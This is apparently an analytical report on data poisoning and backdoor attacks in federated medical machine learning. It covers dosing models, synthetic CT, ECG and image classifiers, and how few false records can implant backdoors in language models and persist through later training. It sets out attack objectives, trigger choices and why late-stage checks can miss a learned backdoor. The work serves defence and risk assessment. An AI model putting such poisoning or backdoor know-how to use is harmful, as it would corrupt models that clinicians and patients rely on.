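Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that this extra freedom sometimes makes no difference to the final result. They studied a form of personalised federated learning in which a shared model links the hospitals' own models. Training looks for the models that minimise

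$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_{n} \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_n$ is hospital $n$'s model, $D_n$ is its records and $\rho$ is the shared model. The loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a hospital's model fits its own records. The other term penalises the distance between each hospital's model and the shared one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A very large $\lambda$ forces the hospitals into what is essentially a single common model, and a small one lets them go their own way.

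Their theorem shows that if an attacker can move the shared model to a chosen target by sending altered updates that settle to a fixed value, then some set of false records would bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The reverse is also true.

The proof relies on the attacker's own model, $\theta_s$. The attacker's records affect the shared model only through $\theta_s$, so an attacker that can set $\theta_s$ to any value can exert any steady pull on the shared model that an altered update could. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that a participant with enough consistent records ends up with the model those records imply, whatever the others send. An honest hospital wants this guarantee because without it the federation might never produce a model that fits its patients, but the guarantee also holds for records an attacker has made up.

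The theorem also requires the loss to be convex, meaning roughly that its surface is bowl-shaped, without separate valleys where training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, so a simple dosing formula could qualify, but neural networks generally do not. The size of the training steps must also stay constant, and the theorem does not cover altered updates that never settle.

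The theorem's most important condition in practice is that the attacker can use as many false records as it needs. The example of ten hospitals with a plain average illustrates this, although the theorem is about the personalised method. If doses were limited to 100 mg, the tenth hospital could still bring the mean to 60 mg, but it would need 6,750 records at that maximum. A hospital known to treat 1,000 such patients could not easily explain them. Limits on the number and content of records can therefore restore some of the difference between false data and altered updates. But the theorem doesn't show that a successful attack needs many false records, and Farhadkhani and colleagues report that one they built needed remarkably few against standard personalised methods.

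The result means that one participant's false records can affect a hospital even if it has its own model. A large hospital's model depends mostly on its own records, so a distorted shared model may do it little harm. A small hospital is more exposed because it relies more on the shared model, which is often its reason for joining. The squared-distance penalty above does not limit how hard one participant can pull the shared model. If the penalty uses the plain distance instead, no participant can pull harder than $\lambda$, and Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a smoothed version of this penalty prevented arbitrary manipulation in their experiment. The treatment-effect model by Makhija and colleagues links its hospitals through shared components instead of a penalty, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

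False data can also be harder to expose than an altered update. If a participant that used false data is accused of sending a suspicious update, it can share its dataset and show that it calculated the update correctly. Farhadkhani and colleagues mainly had in mind tasks such as content moderation, where people disagree about the right answer and a participant can always claim its data is sincere. Medical records are easier to check because they can be compared with the original chart, if someone is allowed to see it.

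### Experiments on medical tasks

In the clearest medical experiment, *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that turns a brain MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan. Radiotherapy planners need CT values to calculate how much radiation reaches the tumour and surrounding tissue, and a synthetic scan spares the patient a real one.

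Four centres, with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients, trained the model together for 20 rounds, and all took part in every round. A fifth centre, with 23 patients, was used only for external testing. The researchers corrupted one training centre at a time by blending its MRI and CT scans with random noise of the same average brightness and spread. At the 10% level, each altered scan was nine parts original and one part noise, and at 100% it was all noise.

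They measured the average error in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Without an attack, the error at the outside centre was 107 HU. The table shows how attacks changed this error when the server combined the updates by federated averaging.

| Corrupted centre | Share of training centres' patients | Outside error, 10% noise | Outside error, 50% noise | Outside error, 100% noise |
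|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 111 HU | 122 HU | 192 HU |
| B | 18% | 104 HU | 117 HU | 223 HU |
| C | 27% | 119 HU | 180 HU | 624 HU |
| D | 37% | 121 HU | 207 HU | 787 HU |

At the higher noise levels, the two largest centres did by far the most damage, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to their having more data. This roughly fits the weighted average, but a centre's share of the data doesn't fully explain the damage, since centre B did more than centre A at 100% noise despite having one patient fewer. The errors also grew much faster than the noise. When centre D's noise rose from 50% to 100%, the extra error at the outside centre rose from 100 HU to 680 HU.

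With pure noise from centre C or D, the synthetic scans lost all anatomical structure. These failures are the most dramatic but probably the least worrying for patients, because no radiotherapist would plan treatment on such a scan. At 10% noise from centre D, the outside error rose by only 13 HU, close to the standard deviation of 11 HU. Errors at the honest centres already varied much more than that before any attack, from 69 HU to 119 HU. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise at this level may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary differences between scanners. They also warn that routine quality checks look mainly at whether the anatomy is plausible and could miss a small error in the density values.

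They didn't calculate how these errors would change a radiation dose, so the harm to patients is an inference. The noise was also random, with no chosen direction. An attacker who consistently made one kind of tissue look denser might do more damage with a smaller change, but the experiment didn't test this.

Falsified diagnoses are closer to what a dishonest hospital might enter in a record. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, simulated ten participants training a shared model to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements of sampled cells. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 82% when two of the ten falsified some of their labels, and to 75% when two altered their model updates instead. This fits the idea that an attacker can do more harm by controlling the update.

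The experiment is small, with 397 training cases split among ten participants, about 40 each, and 86 test cases. The drop in accuracy from 94.2% to 82% amounts to about ten more misclassified tumours. The direction of the errors is also unclear. The published settings relabel benign tumours as malignant, which would lead to needless procedures, but the formula flips labels in both directions, which would also lead to missed cancers.

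A more serious problem is how Alruwaili and Moulahi arrived at some of their numbers. They write that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that they adopted "expected" scores for detecting dishonest participants. The accuracy figures may be real measurements, but these statements make them weak evidence. At most, they agree with better-documented results.

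Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, describe more fully how the damage grows with the number of falsifiers. Their model sorted heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five types, four of them abnormal. Five participants each had an equal batch from a training set of about 13,000 heartbeats. The researchers used split federated learning, in which each participant runs only the first layers of a neural network and sends the intermediate results and the labels to a server that runs the rest.

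The model started with an accuracy of 88.9%. In the strongest attack, the falsifiers gave all their heartbeats the same label. With one falsifier in five, accuracy fell to 87.0% when the participants ran two layers of the network and to 75.0% when they ran three. With two in five, it fell to 33.9% and 26.5%, respectively. The second falsifier therefore reduced accuracy far more than the first, at least in the two-layer version.

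In a narrower attack, participants relabelled only one type of heartbeat as another. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in either version when one participant in five did this, and by about 6 points when two in five did. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect on patients with the affected type of heartbeat.

These results also come from a simplified setting. Each participant had a similar mix of heartbeats, whereas real hospitals see different patients. The heartbeats came from only 48 recordings and the researchers split them at random, so heartbeats from the same recording could be in both the training and test data. That would tend to overstate the model's accuracy on new patients, though it's harder to say how it would change the effect of an attack.

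### How many dishonest participants to expect

In these medical experiments, either 20% to 40% of the participants are dishonest or one out of only four is. Some security researchers regard such shares as unrealistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that leading attacks assume up to 25% dishonest participants and that some defences allow for 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

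In one study, researchers reran attacks with shares of malicious participants that they considered practical for large federations. Models that simply averaged participants' updates lost less accuracy than earlier work had suggested. When 0.1% of participants trained on false data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% in recognising handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% in classifying small photographs, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a set of shopping records. Accuracy fell further, to 73.4%, 82.9% and 76.4% respectively, when only 0.01% of participants altered their updates directly. With simple defences, attacks by even 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

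Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pursue the same objection with newer attacks in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them dishonest, and the server picked ten at random each round. The participants also had different data, computing power and connections. Attacks that had looked reliable under ideal conditions often became erratic, and some damaged the model's ordinary accuracy enough to make the attack detectable.

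Chen and colleagues' preprint reports results only for backdoors. They left out their incomplete results on attacks that reduce overall accuracy, and the text still contains drafting notes. Several attacks still worked on images and text, and one worked consistently on Texas100, a set of hospital-stay records. They do not claim that the danger has gone away.

Much of the protection in Chen and colleagues' simulation comes from randomly selecting ten of the 100 participants each round. An attacker who controls one participant can send an update in one round out of ten on average, and the chance of that participant being picked five rounds in a row is 0.001%. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 participants to be 99% sure of having at least four of the ten in a given round. Some earlier attacks assumed this would happen in every round.

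Hospital federations usually don't pick participants at random for each round. All four centres took part in every round of the Karlsruhe experiment, and a small federation usually needs every member. A dishonest hospital therefore has a chance to influence every round, as the earlier attacks assumed.

A single hospital can also be a much larger share of a federation than the false-data participants were in Shejwalkar and colleagues' main figures. If all hospitals have the same number of records, one hospital is 20% of a federation of five and 2% of a federation of fifty, and even 2% is 20 times the share used in those figures. One centre is a quarter of the Cancer AI Alliance's members and would be more than 1% of the 74 centres that the National Cancer Institute hopes to connect.

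The table extends the two earlier examples to federations of other sizes. Each hospital has 1,000 records, and only one hospital is dishonest. In the average-dose example, it reports 60 mg, while the honest mean is 30 mg. In the rare-variant example, it lists 180 false carriers at 40 mg, while each honest hospital has 20 true carriers at 20 mg.

| Hospitals | Dishonest share | Average dose (honest mean: 30 mg) | Carriers' dose, joint fit (true need: 20 mg) | Carriers' dose, separate fits |
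|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 36.0 mg | 33.8 mg | 24.0 mg |
| 10 | 10% | 33.0 mg | 30.0 mg | 22.0 mg |
| 20 | 5% | 31.5 mg | 26.4 mg | 21.0 mg |
| 50 | 2% | 30.6 mg | 23.1 mg | 20.4 mg |

Adding hospitals limits the effect on the average dose. With fifty hospitals, one dishonest member can raise it by only 2%, even if it reports double the honest mean. But joint fitting would still give carriers a dose more than 15% too high. The objection that the assumed shares are unrealistic is therefore stronger for errors that affect everyone than for errors in a rare group, where one hospital can supply much of the data.

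Shejwalkar and colleagues also report that false data were completely ineffective in small federations of up to a hundred institutions, even with plain averaging. This is the strongest evidence against the concern about hospitals. The heartbeat experiment partly supports it, since one falsifier in five reduced accuracy by only 2 percentage points in one version. But the 14-point drop in the other version and the Karlsruhe results do not fit such a general claim.

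The difference may be partly due to what the researchers measured. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that aim to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy, which changes only when a prediction moves from one category to another. If false records lower a tumour's estimated probability of being malignant from 90% to 60%, the model still classifies it as malignant and its accuracy stays the same. But any shift in a dosing model's parameters directly changes the dose it recommends, as in the ten-hospital average, and the synthetic CT scans have the same property. The finding about small federations is good evidence that one hospital will struggle to ruin a classifier with false labels, but it doesn't show whether one hospital could shift a dose.

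Some of their advice carries over to hospitals. They found that limiting how much data each participant can contribute is highly effective against false data. In the ten-hospital example, a limit of 1,000 records would remove the extra weight a hospital gains by claiming 4,000 and keep the mean at 33 mg. It would also reduce the weight of any honest hospital that really had 4,000 patients. The limit would not help with the rare variant, because the tenth hospital's 180 false carriers fit within its 1,000 records.

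Protection against poisoning is also less common than the research literature might suggest. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and only three offer an aggregation rule designed to resist it. Many federations would therefore use plain averaging by default, so experiments on that method are relevant to them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, without measurements, that altered updates are unlikely among institutions such as hospitals and banks, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This is reasonable for software tampering, since a hospital that altered its training software would risk its reputation and a lawsuit, and an intruder would have to get past its security staff. But well-maintained software would still process false records, and a contract binds the hospital more effectively than the researcher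 or coordinator who enters the data.

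## How an error can be confined to selected patients

In the ten-hospital example, the false records changed the model's recommended dose for carriers of a rare variant but barely affected its average error. A backdoor also makes a model perform worse for a few patients than it does overall, because it causes an error only when an input contains the trigger.

### How one model learns both behaviours

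Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, set two requirements for a backdoor. The model must give ordinary answers to ordinary inputs, and it must give the attacker's answer to any input that contains the trigger. In training, these become two terms of one objective, which the software tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(w) = (1-q)\,\overline{\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)} \;+\; q\,\overline{\ell\big(f_w(x^{*}),\,y^{*}\big)}$$

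Here $f_w(x)$ is the output for patient $x$ of a model with parameters $w$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $\ell$ measures the gap between output and answer. Asterisks mark an input with the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, bars denote averages, and $q$ is the share of false records in the training data. The left-hand term is small when the model is accurate for ordinary patients, and the right-hand term is small when the trigger reliably produces the chosen answer.

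If a fraction $q$ of the records pair the trigger with the chosen answer, ordinary training software will minimise this objective without the attacker having to program it.

A large neural network can make both terms small because it has spare capacity for an additional rule. A simple dosing formula has less capacity. Suppose it has one term for age and another for a second drug. False doses for older patients on that drug will change one or both terms, which also changes the dose for younger patients on the drug or for older patients who don't take it. To confine the error to older patients on the drug, the formula would need a term for the combination.

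A test of average accuracy mostly measures how a model performs on patients without the trigger, the feature that activates a backdoor. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the trigger, and the model is right for 90% of each group. If a backdoor makes it wrong for all 100, accuracy falls only to 89.1%. If the trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to scans, the test set contains no marked scans, so the measured accuracy doesn't fall.

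Testing groups of patients separately can expose an error that depends on a patient characteristic if the hospital tests the right group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, taken two at a time, define 180 groups. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about nine of these would look abnormal by chance even in a sound model. A total failure among 100 patients would still stand out, but a weaker error in a smaller group might not.

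Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. They have to compare this with the background rate, which is how often an unattacked model gives the same output for the same inputs.

### Artificial and natural triggers

An artificial trigger is something the attacker adds to the input, such as a mark in the corner of a scan. The attacker has to add it again when a patient comes for diagnosis, and so needs access to that patient's scan as well as to the training data. A natural trigger is a feature that some patients already have, such as an age band, a genotype or a co-prescribed drug. The attacker doesn't have to alter any records after training, and the error affects patients with that feature at every hospital that uses the model.

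Natural triggers also have a disadvantage for the attacker. Honest hospitals treat patients with the same genotype or drug, and their records contradict the false ones. An artificial mark usually avoids this problem because honest hospitals have no scans with the mark.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) compared natural and artificial triggers in federated language models. The natural trigger was a common English adverb, and the artificial one was a meaningless string of letters. When false data made up 10% of the training data and was spread across all participants, the natural trigger succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of cases and the artificial one in 93% to 98%.

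The experiment used general-knowledge questions, though, and its trigger was an adverb, which has no natural connection with the right answer. A genotype often affects the right dose, so a model would already have learned something about it from genuine records. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a genotype or a second drug would work as a trigger in a dosing model. The researchers suggest that distinctive formats in medical records could serve as natural triggers, but they did not test this on clinical text. The clinical tests below used images.

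### A test on medical images

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026), a study of federated models that classify medical images, includes a backdoor test. The models used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match pictures with descriptions. Five participants trained a small classifier on top of CLIP for 50 rounds, leaving the part of CLIP that processes images unchanged.

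The images came from MedMNIST, a public benchmark collection. PathMNIST has nine classes of bowel tissue, OrganAMNIST has eleven classes of organ on CT scans, and TissueMNIST has eight classes of kidney cell. Fime and colleagues combined the participants' models using federated averaging and three other methods. FedProx discourages a participant's model from moving far from the shared one. With FedBN, each participant keeps its own layers that adjust for differences in the data. FedPer, a personalised method, gives each participant its own final classifier.

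The table compares accuracy on ordinary images without an attack and after one. It gives a range where the results differed between the three attack strengths.

| Method | Images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | PathMNIST | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.93% |
| Federated averaging | OrganAMNIST | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Federated averaging | TissueMNIST | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
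| FedProx | PathMNIST | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| FedProx | OrganAMNIST | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| FedProx | TissueMNIST | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–99.98% |
| FedBN | PathMNIST | 72.9% | 37.3–41.5% | 49.1–65.8% |
| FedBN | OrganAMNIST | 72.9% | 44.7–45.3% | 47.9–59.2% |
| FedBN | TissueMNIST | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97.0–99.7% |
| FedPer | PathMNIST | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
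| FedPer | OrganAMNIST | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |
| FedPer | TissueMNIST | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

The attacks with the highest success rates, which were under federated averaging, are poor examples of a confined error. On PathMNIST, accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, so the model failed on most images and any routine test would have revealed the problem. On TissueMNIST, accuracy after the attack was 32.07% under both federated averaging and FedPer, at every strength. That would happen if the model gave almost every image the same common label. If that was also the attacker's chosen label, a 100% success rate would not show that the trigger had any effect.

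The FedProx results are more worrying. On PathMNIST, the attack succeeded on about half of the triggered images without reducing ordinary accuracy. On TissueMNIST, it succeeded on nearly all of them, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, though it was already below 50%.

The attack's 0% success rate against FedPer on OrganAMNIST is weak evidence that personalisation protects patients. FedPer's accuracy there was only 41% even without an attack, and the attack's success rate on TissueMNIST was 100%. The 100% is also puzzling, because Fime and colleagues describe FedPer's participants as sharing only the part of the model that training leaves unchanged, which would give a dishonest participant no obvious way to affect the others. The figure may be for the attacked participant's own model.

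The paper leaves out some details that a hospital would need to judge the risk. In its general threat model, the attacker controls one participant out of five, but its description of the backdoor test refers only to "compromised clients", without a number. It defines weak, medium and strong attacks for its main experiments, which distort images at the time of diagnosis, but not for the backdoor. It also gives no background rates, so FedPer's 9% to 11% on PathMNIST could be partly or wholly ordinary errors. In *Secure Yet Fragile*, a news item from the researchers' university, Nussbaum (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ahmed Imteaj, as saying that a vulnerability at one site could spread to the shared model. The FedProx results fit this, but they don't establish that one dishonest participant is enough, because the paper doesn't give the number used in the test.

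MedMNIST images also differ greatly from those used in clinical practice. The standard versions measure 28 by 28 pixels, whereas a pathologist's slide can have billions. A small mark covers a much larger share of a tiny image, and shrinking a scan removes details that might otherwise keep a model from learning a false association. The models classify single images without using a patient's history or making a treatment decision, so the success rates do not measure how often patients would be harmed.

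An earlier paper, *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025), describes an attack that instead lowers a model's overall accuracy. The attack distorts selected parts of chest X-rays, lymph-node slides and photographs of skin lesions. "Minimal" refers to how much the images are distorted, not to the number of false records. With a distortion budget of 24%, the attack reportedly reduced test accuracy by 44.49%. A hospital with reliable data of its own could detect this loss with an ordinary test. The abstract reports no error confined to selected patients.

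### Whether a few hundred false records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 false samples can compromise a health-care model, no matter how large its training set is. If this were true of federated models, adding honest hospitals would give no protection against a backdoor.

Their evidence for federated learning is weaker than it looks. Their table of attacks includes federated fine-tuning of a language model, in which one dishonest participant with 250 false samples achieves a success rate of at least 60%. For this result, they cite a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues on instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to follow instructions. But Wan and colleagues attacked a single model, T5, not a federation.

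*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the main support for the claim that the size of the dataset doesn't matter. According to the paper, earlier studies of this later stage of training, including Wan and colleagues', did not examine how the attack's success changed with the mixture of clean and false data. Those studies can show that a small number of samples is enough in one setting, but not that it would be enough in a much larger dataset.

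Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. They added false documents to the training text to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 false documents, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it did not work with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

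These results are strong for the setting they cover, central training with an artificial trigger. Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more false data.

Abtahi and colleagues apply the claim to a federation of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each. One hospital has 250 false records, which are 1.25% of its own records but 0.025% of the million in the federation. Both percentages matter under federated averaging, because the hospital trains its copy of the model on its own records and the server then gives that copy a weight of 2%.

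Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on false examples to learn a backdoor. In central training, those steps all change the same model, but in a federation they change one hospital's copy, and averaging it with the other hospitals' copies keeps only a small part of the change.

A simple model shows how much this might matter. Let the strength of a backdoor run from 0, when the shared model has learned nothing of it, to 1, when it has learned it completely. The dishonest hospital has weight $s$, and its training closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining gap each round. The honest hospitals' training erases a fraction $r$ of the backdoor from their own copies. After many rounds the strength settles at

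$$b = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-s)\,r}$$

With $s$ = 0.02 and $c$ = 0.9, if honest training erases none of the backdoor, it reaches 60% of full strength after 50 rounds and 97% after 200. If honest training erases 5% of it each round, its strength levels off at 27%. Averaging therefore slows the attack in both cases, but the backdoor stays well below full strength only if honest training erases some of it. A real network wouldn't follow this formula exactly, and the backdoor's success rate need not rise in proportion to its strength.

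This makes natural triggers more sensitive to the share of false records, because honest hospitals' patients with the same feature increase $r$. The relevant share is the one among patients with that feature, as in the rare-variant example.

Raising the dose for everyone is even harder. If 250 records in a million each report 60 mg when the true average is 30 mg, they raise the average by only 0.0075 mg. The finding that the number of false records matters more than their share therefore cannot apply to every kind of error. It is most plausible when the false records teach the model something that no accurate record contradicts.

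### What happens in federated experiments

The most direct check comes from *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a summer school tutorial from October of that year. The tutorial trained a model to recognise simple drawings such as circles, stars and clouds. Ten participants held 12,310 training images between them, and all took part in each of the 50 rounds of federated averaging. Dishonest participants added a trigger to 20% of their images and gave these a false label.

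| Dishonest participants | Images with trigger | Share of all images | Success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 242 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 843 | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 1,234 | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 2,462 | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

One participant with 242 false images had almost no effect, although the federation had about 80 times less data than the one Abtahi and colleagues imagine. With three dishonest participants, the attack worked on more than a fifth of triggered images, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The experiment can't show whether the number of false images or their share of the data mattered more, because the total amount of data was fixed and both rose together. It does show that about 250 false records are not always enough for an attack to work.

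The experiment may also understate the danger, because the participants trained only the last layer of the network and the success rates were still rising when training stopped. Training only that layer meant the model could not learn a new way to detect the trigger. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and both work for a company that sells federated learning software.

They also tested false labels without a mark, which is closer to a natural trigger. Dishonest participants labelled all their circles as doughnuts. When five of the ten participants did this, the error rate on circles stayed at the background level of 0.6%, but those five happened to hold only 21% of the circles. Three participants who held 64% of the circles raised the error rate to 12.6%, and all ten raised it to 97.8%. The share of false labels among circles explains these results far better than the number of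 dishonest participants. A 21% share could still shift the result in a dosing model, unlike in a classifier.

*SABRE-FL* (2025) tested a federation that adapts a model by training only a short learned prompt. When a quarter of the participants were dishonest, the attack succeeded on 93.9% of triggered images in a set of aircraft photographs but on only 41.7% in a set of flower photographs. Accuracy on images without the trigger hardly changed in either set. Since success rates can differ this much between two sets of photographs, a single limit on the number of false records is unlikely to be safe for all medical tasks.

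How false records are distributed among participants can matter as much as their number. In question-answering experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in less than 1% of cases when 10% of one participant's data was false (1% of the total), and in more than 60% when four participants each had 10% false data (4% of the total). When all ten participants had 2% false data, it succeeded in more than 70% of cases, with half as many false records as when four participants had them.

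According to Zhao and colleagues, this happens because false records with the same trigger push every affected model in the same direction. Their effects add up when the updates are averaged, while unrelated differences between participants partly cancel. All the participants in these experiments were honest, but some had unknowingly collected data from a contaminated source. For hospitals, the nearest equivalents would be a shared data supplier, or a group of patients who gave the same false history at many clinics. However, all ten participants had a similar mix of data, which real hospitals would not have.

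*ProtegoFed*, a second paper from the same group, also found that backdoor behaviour began when about 2% of the data across all participants was false and became pronounced at about 10%. In its proposed defence, each participant looks for records that affect the model in an unusual way and compares summaries with the others. Zhao and colleagues report that this defence found 92% to 100% of the false records in tests on general datasets. It relies on every participant being honest and willing to remove those records, which may be a reasonable assumption if the false data came from a contaminated supplier, but not if a hospital is dishonest.

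### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Training on honest data tends to weaken a backdoor. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, define its lifespan as the number of consecutive honest steps for which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. If each step leaves a fraction $d$ of the success rate, then a rate that starts at $A_0$ becomes

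$$A_k = A_0\,d^{\,k}$$

after $k$ steps. A backdoor that starts at 90% and keeps 95% of its success rate at each step would stay above 50% for 11 steps.

Seddik and colleagues combine this fading with random selection of trainers and occasional checks of their work. They prove that under their assumptions the attacker's chance of success tends to zero, and in their experiments checking 10% of the steps suppressed the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy. But in their system only one trainer updates the model at a time, so a run of honest trainers can erase the backdoor. In a federation where every hospital takes part in every round, a dishonest hospital renews the backdoor each time, so it starts to fade only when that hospital leaves or corrects its records.

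How quickly a backdoor fades depends on the attack and on how the honest participants train. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the honest participants' learning rate, which sets the size of their training steps, could cut the lifespan of a simple backdoor by up to 79.8%. Even a moderate increase in the rate shortened it considerably, with similar accuracy on the main task. However, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that honest updates did not dilute a purpose-built backdoor when 10% to 25% of participants were dishonest. A federation therefore can't assume that expelling the hospital responsible for an error will soon remove the error. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests, continues training for 300 rounds after an attack stops to measure how long the attack's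 effects last.

A lack of suspicious updates doesn't prove that a model has recovered. According to Zhao and colleagues, the false records influence training most while the model is learning the backdoor. Once the model has learned it, those records produce little further error to correct, and updates from affected participants look much like the rest. A check that starts late in training could therefore find nothing unusual while the backdoor is still in the model.

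Many hospitals would also fine-tune a shared model on their own patients' data before using it. For language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. After a loss of that size, a backdoor that had worked 90% of the time would still work 27% to 45% of the time, which is a serious error rate for the affected patients. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the false examples. They consider earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training stages inconclusive.

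The effect of fine-tuning a medical model on a hospital's own data would probably depend on the trigger. If the trigger is an artificial mark, the hospital's scans would not contain it, so fine-tuning would weaken the link between the mark and the error only as a side effect of learning other things. If the trigger is a natural trait, such as a genetic variant, data from patients who have it could correct the error directly, provided the hospital had enough of them. For a variant that 2% of people carry, a hospital with 1,000 patients might have 20 carriers, but one with 100 patients would have two on average and might have none.

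## How false records change predicted drug doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but its safe range is narrow. Too much leads to bleeding and too little leads to clotting. Doctors check the effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), which reflects how long a patient's blood takes to clot and should be between 2 and 3 for most patients. The dose that achieves this varies severalfold with age, weight, other drugs and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

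*Improved stacking ensemble learning based on feature selection* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) built a warfarin dosing model from the medical history, genotype and other medications of 641 patients in southern China who were already on a stable dose. Larger datasets are hard to assemble. *Machine learning models to predict the warfarin discharge dosage* used records from a single Korean hospital because ethical and privacy concerns kept the researchers from getting records elsewhere. They concluded that their model could not be generalised to other ethnic groups. Federated learning could help with this problem, but most of the evidence on falsified warfarin data comes from experiments that kept all the records in one place.

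### An attack as two nested problems

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. A linear dosing model multiplies each patient characteristic by a coefficient and adds the results. Training chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. LASSO penalises their absolute size, which reduces many to zero, and ridge regression penalises their squares.

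The attacker's task has two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta_p) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The software fits the parameters $\theta$ to the genuine records $D_{tr}$ and the false records $D_p$ together by minimising the loss $L$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false records to maximise $W$, the fitted model's error on a set of genuine patients $D'$. Changing the false records changes the fitted model, so the attacker has to work out how the parameters would change, adjust the records and repeat until the error stops rising. This is practical for a linear model because an exact formula gives the effect of a small change in one record on the fitted coefficients.

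The researchers used 1,400 records from an international warfarin dataset of about 5,700 patients. The attacker had full knowledge of the training records, the model and its parameters, and could choose both the patient characteristics and the dose in each false record, within the range of the genuine data. The model was trained centrally, so the experiment did not include hospitals sending model updates.

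Each model was probably trained on far fewer than 1,400 records. Jagielski and colleagues split their data equally between training, validation and testing. If they split the 1,400 records this way, each model was trained on about 467 genuine records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, where a fifth of all training records are false, the attacker would have added about 117 false ones. With 167 inputs, the model would have had fewer than three genuine records per coefficient, which probably made it easier to distort than a model trained on thousands.

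The table shows how much the attack changed the predicted doses at that poisoning rate.

| Share of patients | Change in dose, LASSO | Change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37% | at least 32% |
| 75% | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| 50% | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| 25% | at least 224% | at least 274% |
| 10% | at least 359% | at least 460% |

Jagielski and colleagues list these figures as quantiles in their table, so 139% is the median change under LASSO, and a tenth of patients had changes of 359% or more. In their text, they instead call some of the figures averages and describe 359% as a maximum.

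The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. A patient on that dose whose prediction rose by 139% would get about 72 mg. The published figures are absolute differences, so this assumes that the change was an increase. A linear formula can also lower a prediction by more than 100%, which would give a negative dose that no doctor could prescribe.

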